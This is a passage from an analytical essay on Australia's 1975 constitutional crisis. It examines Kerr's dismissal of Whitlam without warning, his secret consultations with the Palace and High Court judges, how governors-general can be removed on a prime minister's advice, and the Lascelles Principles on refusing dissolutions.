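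But these reasons support acting some time in November, not necessarily on the 11th. If Kerr had waited another week, the same timetable would have allowed an election just before Christmas. The new government could still have obtained supply on the day of its appointment, as Fraser did, and nobody would have gone unpaid. Waiting would have meant a later election and a smaller margin for error.

Whitlam's ministers had proposed other ways to pay public servants and contractors when the money ran out. Kerr rejected these proposals in one sentence as no satisfactory alternative to supply. Harris thinks Kerr had to choose between waiting for the government to act unlawfully and resolving the impasse himself. However, the government had not yet carried out the proposals, and the courts could have ruled on them. Evatt's objection to Lang's dismissal therefore applies more strongly to Whitlam's,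 because Lang's officials were already carrying out the disputed order.

### Could a half-Senate election have broken the deadlock?

The half-Senate election that Prime Minister Gough Whitlam wanted could have ended the deadlock over the budget, but not reliably. Most of the senators elected would not have taken their seats until July 1976. Only six could have sat at once: the winners of four new seats for the mainland territories and of two seats that New South Wales and Queensland had filled by appointment. Labor might have won enough of these to pass the budget, but it might equally have failed, leaving the deadlock in place and the government without money. State governors also had to issue the writs for the election in their states, which gave unfriendly state governments a chance to obstruct it.

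Kerr wrote that he would have rejected the proposal because it offered no prompt or sufficiently clear prospect of a solution. He had precedent for requiring that the government have funding before an election. The Parliament of Australia records that governors-general granted the double dissolutions of 1914 and 1974 only on the assurance or condition that the public service would have funds during the campaign. Whitlam could not give that assurance while the Senate held up the budget.

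Kerr could have told both Whitlam and Fraser, though, that he would accept a half-Senate election if the Senate first passed a few weeks of interim supply. If Fraser had agreed, voters would have had a say on the Senate's conduct without Kerr dismissing anyone. Responsibility for the next step would have been much clearer if Fraser had refused.

### Should Kerr have warned him?

No law required Kerr to warn Whitlam. In his letter of dismissal, Kerr relied on Whitlam's earlier statements that he would never resign or advise an election for the House, and that Kerr could get one only by dismissing him. If that was Whitlam's settled position, a warning would have changed nothing.

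But Whitlam took this position while he believed that Kerr would not act, and people often back down when a threat turns out to be serious. He never had to choose between calling an election as prime minister and fighting one after his dismissal. The first was plainly better for him, and it would also have given Kerr the House election he wanted without a dismissal. Sir Philip Game had at least told Lang in writing what he had to do to keep his job.

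Victoria's governor, Sir Dallas Brooks, took a gentler approach when the state's upper house refused supply in 1952, first bringing the party leaders together to look for a settlement. Kerr held talks with Whitlam, Fraser and two ministers, but he did not tell Whitlam what he would do if the talks failed. He later acknowledged consulting the chief justice before the dismissal, so at least one outsider knew more than the prime minister did. Kerr's defenders answer that Whitlam, if warned, could have sought his removal. That may explain Kerr's silence, but he did not include it in his published reasons.

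Kerr's most serious fault seems to be that he dismissed Whitlam without warning him. If warned, Whitlam might have called an election, making the dismissal unnecessary, or he might have refused, making Kerr's claim that he had no alternative far stronger.

### Did the House's vote oblige Kerr to recall Whitlam?

Whitlam told the House that afternoon that the deadlock was over and that he should be prime minister, because the budget had passed and his party had the majority. Pearls and Irritations' *The Second Dismissal* makes the same case and treats the decision to leave Fraser in office as a separate wrong. The argument is strong, because Kerr had dismissed Whitlam for lack of supply, and supply had passed by 2.30 pm. By mid-afternoon Whitlam also had the House's confidence, so Kerr had the usual ground for refusing Fraser an election, which is that a rival could govern.

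Against this, the Senate had released the money only because Fraser was in office and had promised an election. If Kerr had then recalled Whitlam, he would have obtained the budget from the opposition by what amounted to a trick, without an election. Kerr also learned little from the House's vote, since he already knew that Whitlam had a majority when he appointed Fraser as a caretaker until the election. Kerr was probably entitled to keep to his plan at half past four if he had been right to dismiss Whitlam at one o'clock. Otherwise, the vote gave him an easy chance to correct his mistake.

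Kerr's treatment of the Speaker, Gordon Scholes, is harder to defend. Scholes had an appointment to deliver a formal message from the House, but Kerr dissolved the House 15 minutes before they were due to meet. Hearing him first would have taken a few minutes. Scholes wrote to the Queen the next day that this was an act of contempt for the House, and asked her to restore Whitlam. Her private secretary replied on 17 November that the Constitution gave these powers to the governor-general and that it would not be proper for her to intervene.

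### What the election settled

The coalition won the election of 13 December with majorities in both chambers and a record 55-seat lead in the House. Mirko Bagaric, dean of Swinburne Law School, argues in Kerr's favour that although an unelected official removed Whitlam, the process that followed was wholly democratic and let the people judge the dismissal.

The election result shows that most voters did not want Whitlam back, and that Kerr had not forced on Australians a government they rejected. It does not show that the dismissal was lawful, which depends on the Constitution, or that Kerr needed to act on 11 November. Voters were choosing a government and could not vote separately on the dismissal, and the coalition campaigned mainly on the economy. An opposition also tends to block a budget when it expects to win the resulting election, so its victory is weak evidence that blocking the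 budget was proper.

Fifty years later, politicians still largely divide by party. Harris reports that the Labor prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the dismissal a "political ambush" and the former Labor prime minister Paul Keating called it a "coup". *50th Anniversary of the Dismissal* (Leeser, 2025), a speech by the Liberal politician Julian Leeser, described it as the constitutional resolution of Australia's most acute political crisis. Harris calls both Labor descriptions nonsense because Kerr acted within the text of the Constitution. He is right that it was not a coup, since Kerr used a power that section 64 gave him and sent the dispute to the voters within five weeks. But "ambush" seems a fair description of a dismissal without warning, even a lawful one. Kerr could reasonably have insisted on an election if the government had run out of money. He had a much weaker case for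 forcing one while money remained and the prime minister did not know that his job was at stake.

### What changed afterwards

In 1977 Fraser's government put an amendment on Senate vacancies to a referendum, and 73 per cent of voters and all six states approved it. Under the new section 15, a state must replace a senator with a member of the same party, if one is available. The amendment prevents an opposition from gaining an advantage the way it did in 1975, but does not affect one that wins control of the Senate at an election.

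The other constitutional rules behind the crisis have not changed. The Senate can still refuse supply, and the governor-general can still dismiss a prime minister who has the confidence of the House. Section 57, which sets out how to resolve deadlocks between the chambers, is as slow as it was. In 1999 voters rejected, by about 55 per cent to 45, a proposal to replace the governor-general with a president, which would have been a chance to define the office's powers more clearly. A government discussion paper of 2003 suggested easier ways to resolve deadlocks, but the government did not pursue them. Harris would remove the Senate's power to block supply, or reduce it to a power of delay, and would write down when a governor-general may dismiss a government. He warns that without changes of this kind, the same crisis could happen again.

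## Whom did Kerr consult in secret, and did it matter?

Before he dismissed Whitlam, Sir John Kerr discussed the crisis privately with Buckingham Palace and with two judges of the High Court, Sir Garfield Barwick and Sir Anthony Mason. None of them made the decision for him, and he would probably have dismissed Whitlam without them. But Whitlam had no chance to answer what they told Kerr, and Barwick commented on a question his own court might have had to decide.

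### How the letters became public

Kerr corresponded with the Palace through the Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, who showed her Kerr's letters and usually replied for her. In *Why my battle for access to the 'Palace letters' should matter*, the historian Jenny Hocking counts 116 letters from Kerr and 95 in reply, a total of 211. The National Archives of Australia's *Kerr Palace Letters* now puts the total at 212. The letters date from August 1974 to December 1977 and, with their attachments, fill more than 1,200 pages.

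Kerr's official secretary, David Smith, deposited the letters with the archives in 1978. *Palace Letters are Commonwealth Records* (Nawaz, 2020) recounts that Kerr wanted them closed until 2037. In 1991 the Queen brought the date forward to 2027, but on condition that her private secretary or the governor-general's official secretary could still veto their release. The archives accepted such terms because it classed the letters as Kerr's personal papers. Australian law gives the public access to old "Commonwealth records", but not to personal papers that the archives holds. Because of this classification, Hocking also had no ordinary appeal when the archives refused her access, so in 2016 she went to the Federal Court.

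She lost there in 2018 and lost an appeal in 2019 by two judges to one. The majority reasoned that the Queen could not direct a governor-general's use of his powers, so Kerr must have been writing to her in a personal capacity. This conclusion is strange, because he was reporting to her on his work as governor-general.

In May 2020, the High Court of Australia reversed the decision by 6 to 1 in *Hocking v Director-General of the National Archives of Australia*. The law defines a Commonwealth record as the property of the Commonwealth or one of its institutions. Five judges took "property" here to mean lawful control over who keeps a document. Smith had kept and deposited the letters as official secretary, so the governor-general's office had that control, whoever owned them. A sixth judge relied on Kerr's office having created, received and kept the letters officially. Justice Nettle dissented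 because Kerr had written and kept them on the understanding that they were confidential.

The court only ordered the archives to reconsider Hocking's request, but the archives put the whole correspondence online that July. According to *The Palace Letters*, an extract from Hocking's book published in The Conversation, Kerr had pressed the Queen's next private secretary to release the letters soon after leaving office himself, because he thought they would help his case.

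### What the Palace told him

Kerr raised the possibility of dismissal with the Palace almost four weeks before the Senate blocked the budget. In *Letter by Sir John Kerr*, dated 20 September 1975, he considered what would happen if public servants went unpaid and Whitlam would not advise an election. "I may have to find someone who will", he wrote, though he added that his mind was still open.

Charteris replied with legal opinions of his own. In his *Letter from the Palace* of 2 October, he wrote that to his "untutored eye" the Constitution let the Senate reject money bills. He had already recommended a book by Eugene Forsey, a Canadian senator who held that a refusal of supply always makes it proper to grant an election. That principle supports granting an election a prime minister has asked for much more strongly than it supports imposing one against his wishes.

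The most disputed letter is the one of 4 November, which appears in Charteris's *Letters From The Palace*. In it, Charteris noted that people often argue that the powers to dissolve parliament or refuse a dissolution no longer exist if nobody has used them for many years. He disagreed, and thought the powers influenced behaviour even when unused, but added that a governor-general should use them only "at the very end when there is demonstrably no other course". He also agreed with Kerr that the crisis was still political rather than constitutional, and thought Fraser might yet look for a way to retreat.

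Kerr had meanwhile asked for observations on the interests of the monarchy in Australia. Charteris answered on 5 November that the Queen had no wish to intervene and that Australians had to work the crisis out for themselves. He added that if Kerr did what the Constitution dictated, he could do the monarchy no avoidable harm and would probably do it good.

Kerr told the Palace about the dismissal only after he had carried it out. ABC News' *'Palace letters' between Sir John Kerr, Queen released* quotes his explanation that the responsibility was his and that "it was better for Her Majesty not to know in advance". On 20 November he also explained that he had not warned Whitlam because he feared Whitlam would have him removed first. In his *Letter From The Palace* of 17 November, Charteris praised Kerr for keeping the Queen uninformed, which he thought showed "perfect constitutional propriety".

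Kerr's reason for not telling the Queen is partly sound. If she had known the plan, she would have had to either object, and so interfere in Australian politics, or stay silent and share the blame. But after two months of letters, the Palace already knew that he might dismiss Whitlam. His silence protected her only from knowing that he had decided to do it and when he would act.

### Did the Palace encourage him?

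Hocking thinks Kerr's secret consultation mattered. In *Letters of an insecure and indiscreet John Kerr make a mockery*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she treats the letters of 4 and 5 November as pivotal because Charteris told Kerr, who was considering dismissal, that the contested powers were real. She has also found a handwritten note in Kerr's papers that mentions "Charteris' advice to me on dismissal". In February 2026 she spoke on the Queen's role at the National Archives of Australia's *Uncovering the hidden history of the Whitlam dismissal*, and Scribe had announced a new book by her on the dismissal for that year.

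Twomey reads the same letters as mostly thanking Kerr for information and expressing concern for his wellbeing. She told ABC News that they disposed of "silly conspiracy theories" about British involvement, since an Australian had dismissed an Australian government. In her view, it was Whitlam who hoped for British interference, because he telephoned Charteris on the day of the dismissal to say that he should be prime minister again. This slightly overstates the evidence, since Charteris recorded that Whitlam spoke as a "private citizen" and did not ask him to approach the Queen, only suggesting that Charteris find out from Kerr what was going on.

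The evidence favours Twomey on whether the Palace caused the dismissal. Kerr did not need Charteris to persuade him that he had the power. The Australian Constitution Centre's *The Dismissal* (2023) says that when Kerr was deciding whether to take the job, someone suggested that a governor-general was powerless, and he disagreed, pointing to the Constitution. In his *Letter from Sir John Kerr* of 22 October, he told Charteris that the government's lawyers might find nothing of substance left in the reserve powers, and that he might not accept this in an extreme crisis.

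Charteris's letter of 4 November may also have come too late to matter. Kerr finished one of his letters on 30 October and it reached Charteris on 4 November, according to the dates in the National Archives of Australia's *AA1984/609, Part 2, The Governor-General's periodic confidential reports to the Queen* (2020). If the reply took as long, it would have arrived in Canberra only a day or two before the dismissal.

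But Charteris did more than thank Kerr for his news. He privately gave Kerr, who might act on it, an opinion on the central legal question in an Australian political dispute. He could have told Kerr to ask an Australian lawyer. Buckingham Palace said in 2020 that the royal household had no part in Kerr's decision, which seems accurate about the decision itself but leaves out Charteris's reassurance.

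If Kerr treated the letter as advice, he ignored its main condition, that the reserve powers be used only as a last resort. Mandurah Mail's *The Palace letters* argues that his use of them was not a last resort, which seems right because the money had not run out and he had not warned Whitlam.

### Why Kerr distrusted the government's lawyers

A governor-general would normally get legal advice from the law officers. These are the attorney-general, who is a politician in the government, and the solicitor-general, who is the government's senior professional lawyer. Bar News' *Sir Maurice Byers Lecture 2020* traces Kerr's distrust of them to his first weeks in office.

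After the double dissolution of 1974, Kerr had to sign a proclamation listing the blocked bills on which both chambers would vote together. He doubted that one of them, a bill to create a petroleum and minerals authority, had met the Constitution's timetable. The attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, and the solicitor-general, Sir Maurice Byers, advised him that he was bound by his predecessor's decision to include it, but did not tell him whether the bill qualified.

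Hocking cites this episode as an early sign of Kerr's arrogance and writes that the High Court soon proved him wrong. The court did allow the joint vote, but it later struck down the resulting law because, as Kerr had suspected, the bill had not met the timetable.

Kerr had other grounds for caution. In March 1974 Murphy assured the previous governor-general that a senator the government wanted to make an ambassador had not yet been appointed. In early April the government needed the senator's seat to have fallen vacant earlier, so Murphy argued that the senator had already lost it, and Byers wrote an opinion supporting that argument.

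In October 1975 Kerr asked Whitlam to get the law officers' opinion on a memorandum about the governor-general's powers by Robert Ellicott, an opposition frontbencher. Whitlam insisted that Kerr could receive legal advice only through him, as The Conversation's *Who decides who is to be prime minister?* recounts. The opinion took 16 days. Attorney-General Kep Enderby brought it to Kerr on 6 November, having crossed out Solicitor-General Maurice Byers's signature and written "draft" on it. Enderby told Kerr that he had not read it carefully and that it did not necessarily reflect his views.

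Hocking criticises Charteris for telling Kerr on 4 November that the reserve powers existed without mentioning the law officers' advice to the contrary. But Kerr did not receive their draft advice until two days later, and Bar News reports that in it Byers accepted that Kerr could dismiss Whitlam. Byers argued only that Kerr had no duty to do so, a sensible position that left the decision to Kerr.

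The draft was weaker on history. Byers presented dismissals as extremely rare and did not mention the state of Victoria, where politicians had blocked supply at least nine times to force an election. In 1945 Victoria's governor made the premier, Albert Dunstan, resign when he could not get supply, then appointed a caretaker who obtained it and advised an election. This closely resembles what Kerr did, except that the lower house had refused Dunstan supply.

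### Barwick and Mason

Kerr met Barwick, the chief justice and a former Liberal minister, on 10 November. Barwick confirmed in writing that day that a governor-general had the authority to withdraw a prime minister's commission. Kerr later called this advice a major factor in his decision, according to the National Archives of Australia. But he told the Palace on 11 November, in *Letter from Sir John Kerr*, that he had consulted Barwick "although I had already made up my mind".

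The letter is the better evidence, because Kerr wrote it on the day, before he had critics to answer. It suggests that Barwick's opinion mattered less in making the decision than in defending it. Charteris thought Kerr would be hard to challenge on constitutional grounds with the chief justice behind him. Kerr published the opinion within days, and he told the Palace that Barwick had seemed "quite anxious" for him to do so.

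Judges had advised governors before. In 1952, Victoria's governor consulted two chief justices, including the chief justice of the High Court. The usual defence of this practice is that courts do not review such decisions, so a judge who gives advice is not prejudging a case. Whitlam himself had strengthened this defence in June 1975, when he wanted to remove a minister, Clyde Cameron. He advised Kerr that the governor-general could dismiss Cameron without a hearing and that no court could intervene. Kerr dismissed Whitlam under the same section of the Constitution, though in Cameron's case he had acted on the prime minister's advice.

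This defence may cover what Barwick told Kerr in November, but not an earlier conversation. In September Whitlam was considering sending the budget to Kerr for assent without the Senate's approval, and he and Kerr agreed that the High Court would then have to rule on it. Barwick told Kerr at a dinner that the bills clearly needed the Senate's agreement and that Kerr should refuse assent. If Whitlam had gone ahead, Barwick could have sat on the case after privately telling one of the main participants how he thought it should be decided, which is very hard to defend. So when Kerr approached Barwick in November, Kerr already knew that Barwick took the Senate's side on the underlying question.

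Mason's role stayed secret for decades. Hocking's *The Dismissal Dossier* credits its discovery to her research in Kerr's private papers. Mason has since confirmed that he and Kerr discussed the crisis, and said he told Kerr to warn Whitlam. If he did, Kerr rejected the advice.

### Who should advise a governor-general?

Australia still has no clear rule on this. When Kevin Rudd replaced Julia Gillard as Labor leader in 2013, the governor-general, Quentin Bryce, asked the acting solicitor-general whether she should appoint Rudd prime minister on Gillard's advice. The acting solicitor-general said she should. The Conversation reports that this was controversial because he told her what to do instead of explaining her powers and the conventions and leaving the decision to her.

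A prime minister should not control the advice a governor-general receives when his own job is at stake. Whitlam insisted on doing so, which left Kerr with a late draft that the attorney-general would not endorse and a good excuse to seek advice elsewhere. But a governor-general who chooses an adviser in secret can pick someone who already agrees with him, as Kerr more or less did with Barwick. The prime minister then cannot point out a missing precedent or a mistaken assumption about when the government's money will run out.

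The other possible advisers have problems too. Judges may have to hear a related case. The Palace cannot advise without drawing in the monarch, and Charteris admitted that he was not well versed in the Australian Constitution. Solicitors-general are more independent than ministers, but they mostly work with statutes and court judgments. The evidence about reserve powers is largely in confidential files that can stay closed for decades.

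It would be better for the prime minister and the opposition leader to agree, before any crisis begins, on an outside constitutional lawyer to advise the governor-general. The lawyer would set out in writing what law and convention allow, and the prime minister would get a copy and a short time to reply. In 1975 this would have shown Whitlam that Kerr was seriously considering dismissal and given him time to ask the Queen to remove Kerr, so a governor-general might refuse to use such a procedure.

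## Can a government remove the person who is meant to check it?

In most countries that share the British monarch, a prime minister can have the governor-general removed by advising the monarch to end the appointment. Kerr said this was why he did not warn Whitlam. Removal usually takes days or weeks, but a governor-general can dismiss a prime minister in minutes. If relations break down, each has a reason to act first.

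### Appointed on advice, removed on advice

The British government once had a large say in who became governor-general, and a memorandum in *Documents on Irish Foreign Policy*, a collection of Irish state papers, describes how it lost that influence. A British minister countersigned the commission of the Irish Free State's first governor-general, Timothy Healy, but not that of his successor, James McNeill, who took office in 1928. In 1930 an Imperial Conference of the British and dominion governments declared that only a dominion's own government could advise the king about its governor-general. Australia's prime minister has in effect chosen the governor-general ever since, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About the Office of Governor-General* (2003).

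Australian governors-general usually serve for about five years, but the prime minister can have them removed sooner without giving a reason or winning a vote in parliament. A state governor then stands in until the monarch appoints a successor. In the Irish Free State, the chief justice was meant to fill this role.

Nobody can remove a hereditary monarch by giving advice. A parliament could pass a law to remove one, but in some monarchies that law would need the monarch's signature. Barber thinks that in a crisis the law might count as valid without it. A prime minister can replace a troublesome governor-general without changing the office, whereas forcing out a monarch puts the monarchy itself in question. The threat of removal is therefore much more useful against a governor-general, at least in an ordinary political dispute.

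### Three holders who lost office

Éamon de Valera, who became head of the Irish government in 1932, objected to the office of governor-general because it represented the British Crown. The governor-general, James McNeill, had not used a reserve power or threatened to. On 23 April that year, two of de Valera's ministers humiliated McNeill at a reception at the French legation. In June the government asked him not to welcome visitors to a large Catholic congress in his official capacity. McNeill asked de Valera for an apology but never received one (UCD Cultural Heritage Collections, *A considered policy*, 2025).

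De Valera's lawyer Hearne (1932), in *Termination of Appointment of Mr. James McNeill as Governor General*, advised on 5 September that one paragraph of advice to the king would be enough to remove McNeill. De Valera's draft request followed on 9 September. The king preferred a quieter exit, and on 20 September he asked the Irish high commissioner in London to tell McNeill that he had better resign, according to Walshe (1932), in *Telegram from Joseph P. Walshe to Seán Murphy (Geneva)*. Walshe, the senior official at the Irish foreign ministry, liked this idea because no British official would take part.

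De Valera withdrew his request. On 3 October, 24 days after the draft request, the king approved McNeill's departure on de Valera's advice. McNeill left on 1 November, three months before his term would have ended on 1 February 1933. Newspapers reported only that he had lunched with the king and resigned, as in Papers Past's *Irish Governor*.

De Valera's choice of successor mattered more than the removal itself. According to Archontology's *Irish Free State*, the office was empty until 26 November because the chief justice refused to swear the oath of allegiance required to stand in. De Valera then secured the appointment of Domhnall Ua Buachalla, a former member of parliament for his own party. Ua Buachalla lived in a suburban house, did not appear in public and stayed until the government abolished the office in 1936. A government that chooses the successor can pick someone who will never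 use the powers, without changing the law.

Sir Probyn Inniss, the governor of St Kitts-Nevis, did obstruct his government. St Kitts-Nevis was a Caribbean state that governed itself in association with Britain. After the 1980 election, Labour had four seats and two smaller parties had five between them. According to Historic St. Kitts, the website of the country's national archives, some people thought Labour should govern because it had won the most votes. Inniss recognised the smaller parties' coalition, and its leader, Kennedy Simmonds, became premier. The following year, Inniss refused assent to one of the coalition's bills in an argument over whether its title should include Anguilla, an island that had broken away from the state.

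Simmonds asked for Inniss's removal, which took effect on 26 November 1981. A British minister, Richard Luce, told the House of Commons that the working relationship had "broken down irretrievably" and that the conflict was obstructing official business (Hansard (1981)). He did not say when Simmonds made the request, so it is unclear how long the removal took. He also did not say whether Inniss had been right about the bill, and on his reasoning this hardly mattered. That reasoning is a problem for any governor in Inniss's position, because blocking a government will nearly always damage the relationship, and the damage then becomes the ground for removal. The government can also damage the relationship deliberately, as de Valera's ministers had done.

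The attempt to dismiss Sir Serei Eri in Papua New Guinea is much easier to defend. Parliament chooses the governor-general there, not the prime minister. In 1991 a tribunal found the deputy prime minister, Ted Diro, guilty of misconduct in office and recommended his dismissal. Eri, a political ally of Diro, refused to dismiss him. The prime minister, Rabbie Namaliu, moved to have the queen dismiss Eri, who resigned within days. Eri was using his office to protect a minister from the law, and the country would have been worse off if nobody could have removed him.

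### The race to the Palace

Kerr was worried about his own position weeks before the Senate blocked the budget. In mid-September 1975 he told Prince Charles, who was in Papua New Guinea for its independence celebrations, that Whitlam might ask the queen to remove him. Charteris replied in a letter on 2 October that the queen would take such a request "most unkindly" and there would be "considerable comings and goings", though in the end she would have "no option" but to follow her prime minister's advice (quoted in Steketee, 2020, *I think you are playing the 'Vice-Regal' hand with skill and wisdom*).

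Whitlam joked openly about having Kerr recalled. Kerr reported to Charteris on 17 October that Whitlam had wondered aloud whether he would reach the queen with a recall before Kerr could dismiss him. "We all laughed", Kerr added, in a passage reproduced in the Bay Post's *Quotes from the Palace Letters*. After the dismissal, Kerr wrote that he had always sensed something serious behind these remarks, and he called them a threat.

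Kerr also saw Whitlam use the power on someone else. Sir Colin Hannah, the governor of Queensland, held a "dormant commission", which allowed him to stand in as governor-general if necessary. In October he made a speech attacking the federal government. According to the National Archives of Australia's *The Governor-General's periodic confidential reports to the Queen* (2020), Kerr told the Palace on 20 October that Whitlam intended to have the commission withdrawn. Charteris confirmed on 27 October that it had been. Cancelling a stand-in's commission is a much smaller step than removing a governor-general in the middle of a crisis, but Whitlam had acted against a critic, and the queen had followed his advice within about a week.

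In his letter of 20 November, Kerr considered what might have happened if he had given Whitlam 24 hours to decide on an election. Whitlam might have advised the queen to dismiss Kerr at once, leaving her with a governor-general and a prime minister each trying to dismiss the other. If she had agreed, a new governor-general would have faced the same immovable prime minister. If she had delayed, Kerr wrote, he would have had the same problem but been "impotent", or would have faced even more serious decisions.

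He was wrong about being impotent, at least in law, because he would have kept all his powers until the queen ended his appointment. But dismissing the government at that point would have looked like an attempt to save his own job, and many Australians would have found it harder to accept.

How quickly Whitlam could have had Kerr removed depended partly on how the Palace handled such requests. According to Twomey (2020), in *Myths of the palace plot to sack Whitlam debunked*, Elizabeth II insisted on formal written advice, sent queries, asked for legal opinions and wanted the governor-general's response. The delay usually led to a resignation or a local settlement before she had to decide, as with Tuvalu's attempt to remove its governor-general in 2013. Hocking, in *'I never had any doubts about the Palace's attitude'*, calls this an agreement to protect Kerr. Twomey says it was standard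 practice and gave him no comfort. Kerr's use of the word "impotent" supports her claim that he took no comfort from it. The promise of delay also offered little protection, because the same letter says that the queen will give way in the end.

But the procedure weakens Kerr's excuse. His fear of being removed explains why he did not give Whitlam a day's notice, but not why he gave him none. He dismissed Whitlam at one in the afternoon in Canberra, when it was two in the morning in London. With the letter of dismissal ready, he could have given Whitlam an hour to choose between advising an election and losing office. Whitlam could hardly have obtained Kerr's formal removal in that time.

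Kerr also assumed that Whitlam would ignore a warning, so it is hard to know how much the fear of recall alone mattered. David Solomon, one of Whitlam's press secretaries in 1975, treats that fear as decisive. He argues in *The Palace Letters show that the Palace effectively encouraged John Kerr* (Pearls and Irritations, 2020) that after the reply of 2 October Kerr was bound to conclude that he could not warn Whitlam. Steketee doubts that Whitlam would have carried out the threat. Twomey points out that Whitlam would have faced a "destructive political backlash" for removing Kerr during the crisis.

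Kerr's fear of being recalled was probably real, since he raised it almost two months before the dismissal, when he had no decision to defend. But he seems to have given too little weight to how slow and politically damaging a recall would have been. The Palace's opinion of the dismissal is unclear. According to ABC News, Charteris told Kerr on 25 November that his account was "most convincing" and that no other course had been open to him. But Sir William Heseltine, who worked with Charteris at the Palace, recalled in the Australian Monarchist League's *Sir William Heseltine Interviewed* that they both thought Kerr had intervened "too precipitously".

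### Is a warning worth the risk?

A simple calculation shows what this choice depends on. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not estimate anything about 1975.

Suppose that a governor-general believes a prime minister must either call an election or go. A warning settles the crisis with probability *q*, and this is the best outcome, with a value of 1. If the warning fails, the prime minister has the governor-general removed with probability *p*, which has a value of 0. Otherwise the governor-general dismisses the prime minister after all, which has a value of *s*, somewhere between 0 and 1. A dismissal without warning also has the value *s*. Warning first is better when

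*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*s* > *s*.

Let *q* be 0.3 and *s* be 0.6. If the risk of removal is 0.2, warning first is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.636, which is slightly better than the 0.6 from a surprise dismissal. If the risk is 0.5, a warning is worth only 0.51 and surprise is better. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.29. In general, the highest risk worth taking is

*p* = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × [(1 − *s*) / *s*].

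The result depends heavily on *q*, the probability that the warning works. The governor-general should accept a removal risk of only about 0.07 if *q* falls to 0.1, but up to 0.67 if it rises to 0.5. Kerr believed, without testing it, that Whitlam would never give way, and given that belief, even a small risk of recall was a reason not to warn him.

The calculation gives a dismissal the same value whether or not a warning came first, although people are more likely to accept a dismissal as legitimate if the prime minister refused a clear chance to avoid it. If a surprise dismissal is worth only 0.5, while a dismissal after a warning is still worth 0.6, a warning is the better choice up to a removal risk of about 0.52, instead of 0.29. This fairly small penalty reverses the answer when *p* is 0.5.

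It also treats the risk of removal as fixed, but the governor-general can reduce it by setting a shorter deadline. A one-hour deadline carries much less risk than a one-week deadline, but gives the prime minister less time to consult colleagues and back down. The values also depend on the governor-general being right that the prime minister should go. If there is a real chance he is wrong, a warning is worth more, because the prime minister can point out the mistake before it does any damage.

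### Making the holder harder to remove

A constitution could give the governor-general a fixed term that the government cannot cut short. McNeill's term did not protect him because de Valera could end it early. If nobody could end the term, a governor-general could warn the government without risking dismissal, but Eri could also have gone on shielding Diro. Independent Australia's *Pathway to a republic* raises a similar problem with an Australian president. It proposes relying on law instead of convention to make the president follow advice, because a president with a fixed term would not face the threat of removal that now restrains a "recalcitrant Governor-General". A fixed term should also be non-renewable, since someone who hopes for a second term still has to please the prime minister.

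A constitution could instead require a large parliamentary majority for removal, such as two-thirds of the elected chamber. Whitlam's side had only about 54 per cent of the votes when the House rejected Fraser on 11 November 1975. Under a two-thirds rule, Whitlam would have needed opposition votes to remove Kerr. The opposition wanted Kerr to act, so Kerr could safely have warned Whitlam. But the opposition could also have protected Kerr if he had acted improperly to help it. The rule would also let a prime minister choose a loyal governor-general whom the next government could not remove, unless the appointment needed a two-thirds majority as well.

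The republican model that Australians rejected in 1999 would have required two-thirds of parliament to approve a new president, but it would have let the prime minister dismiss the president immediately, with the House voting only afterwards. Kerr at least had some protection because removing him through London would have taken time. A president in his position would have had more reason to dismiss the prime minister without warning.

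The general objection to security of tenure is that it makes the holder unaccountable. An unelected governor-general could dismiss a prime minister, who answers to voters, and nobody could then remove the governor-general. This objection is serious, but the present system makes a governor-general accountable only to the government that the office is supposed to check. Many countries strongly protect judges from removal so that the governments they check cannot dismiss them. A governor-general with the same protection should also have to hear both sides and publish reasons, as judges do.

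A fixed delay before removal seems the best compromise. The prime minister could still have the governor-general removed for any reason, but the removal would take effect only after, say, two weeks. The Palace's habit of asking questions also delays removal, but nobody in a crisis can know for how long. With a fixed delay, a governor-general could give a few days' warning without risking removal before it ran out. In the example above, *p* would fall to zero and warning first would be worth 0.72, against 0.6 for surprise. If the government was not dismissed, it would get its new governor-general within two weeks.

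A governor-general with two weeks left might dismiss the government out of spite. The constitution could prevent most such dismissals by allowing one during the delay only on grounds that the governor-general had given the prime minister in writing before the request for removal. A governor-general who wanted to keep the power of dismissal would then have to warn the prime minister first.

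## When may a request for an election or a suspension of parliament be refused?

A monarch or governor-general can refuse a prime minister an election if someone else could govern with the elected chamber's support. Kerr forced an election on a prime minister who did not want one, but in most of the cases below, the prime minister wanted an election or a suspension of parliament, often because parliament was about to vote against the government.

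The test for refusal is based on its likely consequences. If the head of state rejects a prime minister's advice, the prime minister will probably resign. The head of state then needs a new prime minister, who takes responsibility for the refusal in parliament. If nobody else can govern, the head of state has to call the election anyway, and has taken sides against one party without achieving anything.

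### The Lascelles Principles

Britain's election of February 1950 left the Labour government with a majority of only five, and people began to ask whether George VI would have to grant another election if the prime minister wanted one. The king's private secretary, Sir Alan Lascelles, answered in a letter to The Times, which published it on 2 May under the pseudonym "Senex". He wrote that a prime minister may ask for a dissolution but may not demand one. No wise sovereign would refuse, however, unless satisfied of three things:

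1. The existing Parliament is still "vital, viable, and capable of doing its job".
2. An election would harm the national economy.
3. The sovereign can count on someone else to take over as prime minister and keep a Commons majority for a reasonable time.

All three have to be true before the sovereign refuses, so in most cases the prime minister gets the election.

Under the first principle, the sovereign must judge whether Parliament can still pass laws and approve spending. A parliament elected a few months ago usually has a better claim to continue than one near the end of its term. The second principle requires an economic forecast, which a palace is badly placed to make. The historian Peter Hennessy reported in 1994 that the British government's internal guidance no longer included this principle. The third requires a prediction of how members of parliament will vote over the coming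 months. This third principle matters most, because a parliament that can keep another government in office is almost by definition viable.

The Lascelles Principles have no legal force. They come from a letter that a courtier wrote under a pseudonym, and they could not apply in Britain while the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 was in force.

Lascelles gave two examples of refusals. One was in September 1939, when the South African prime minister, J. B. M. Hertzog, asked parliament to keep the country out of the war with Germany and lost by 80 votes to 67. He then asked the governor-general, Sir Patrick Duncan, for an election. Duncan refused and appointed Jan Smuts, who had led the winning side. Duncan could be fairly sure that Smuts had a majority, because Smuts's side had just won the vote. Smuts governed until the next election, in 1943, and won it.

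### Lord Byng's refusal

Lascelles's other example was Canada in 1926, where he thought all three conditions had seemed to be met but the third "proved illusory". Arthur Meighen's Conservatives had won the most seats in the October 1925 election, but not a majority. The Liberal prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, stayed in office with the votes of the Progressives, a party supported mainly by farmers. In June 1926 the House of Commons was debating a motion to censure his government over corruption in the customs department. King expected to lose, and before the vote he asked the governor-general, Lord Byng, for an election.

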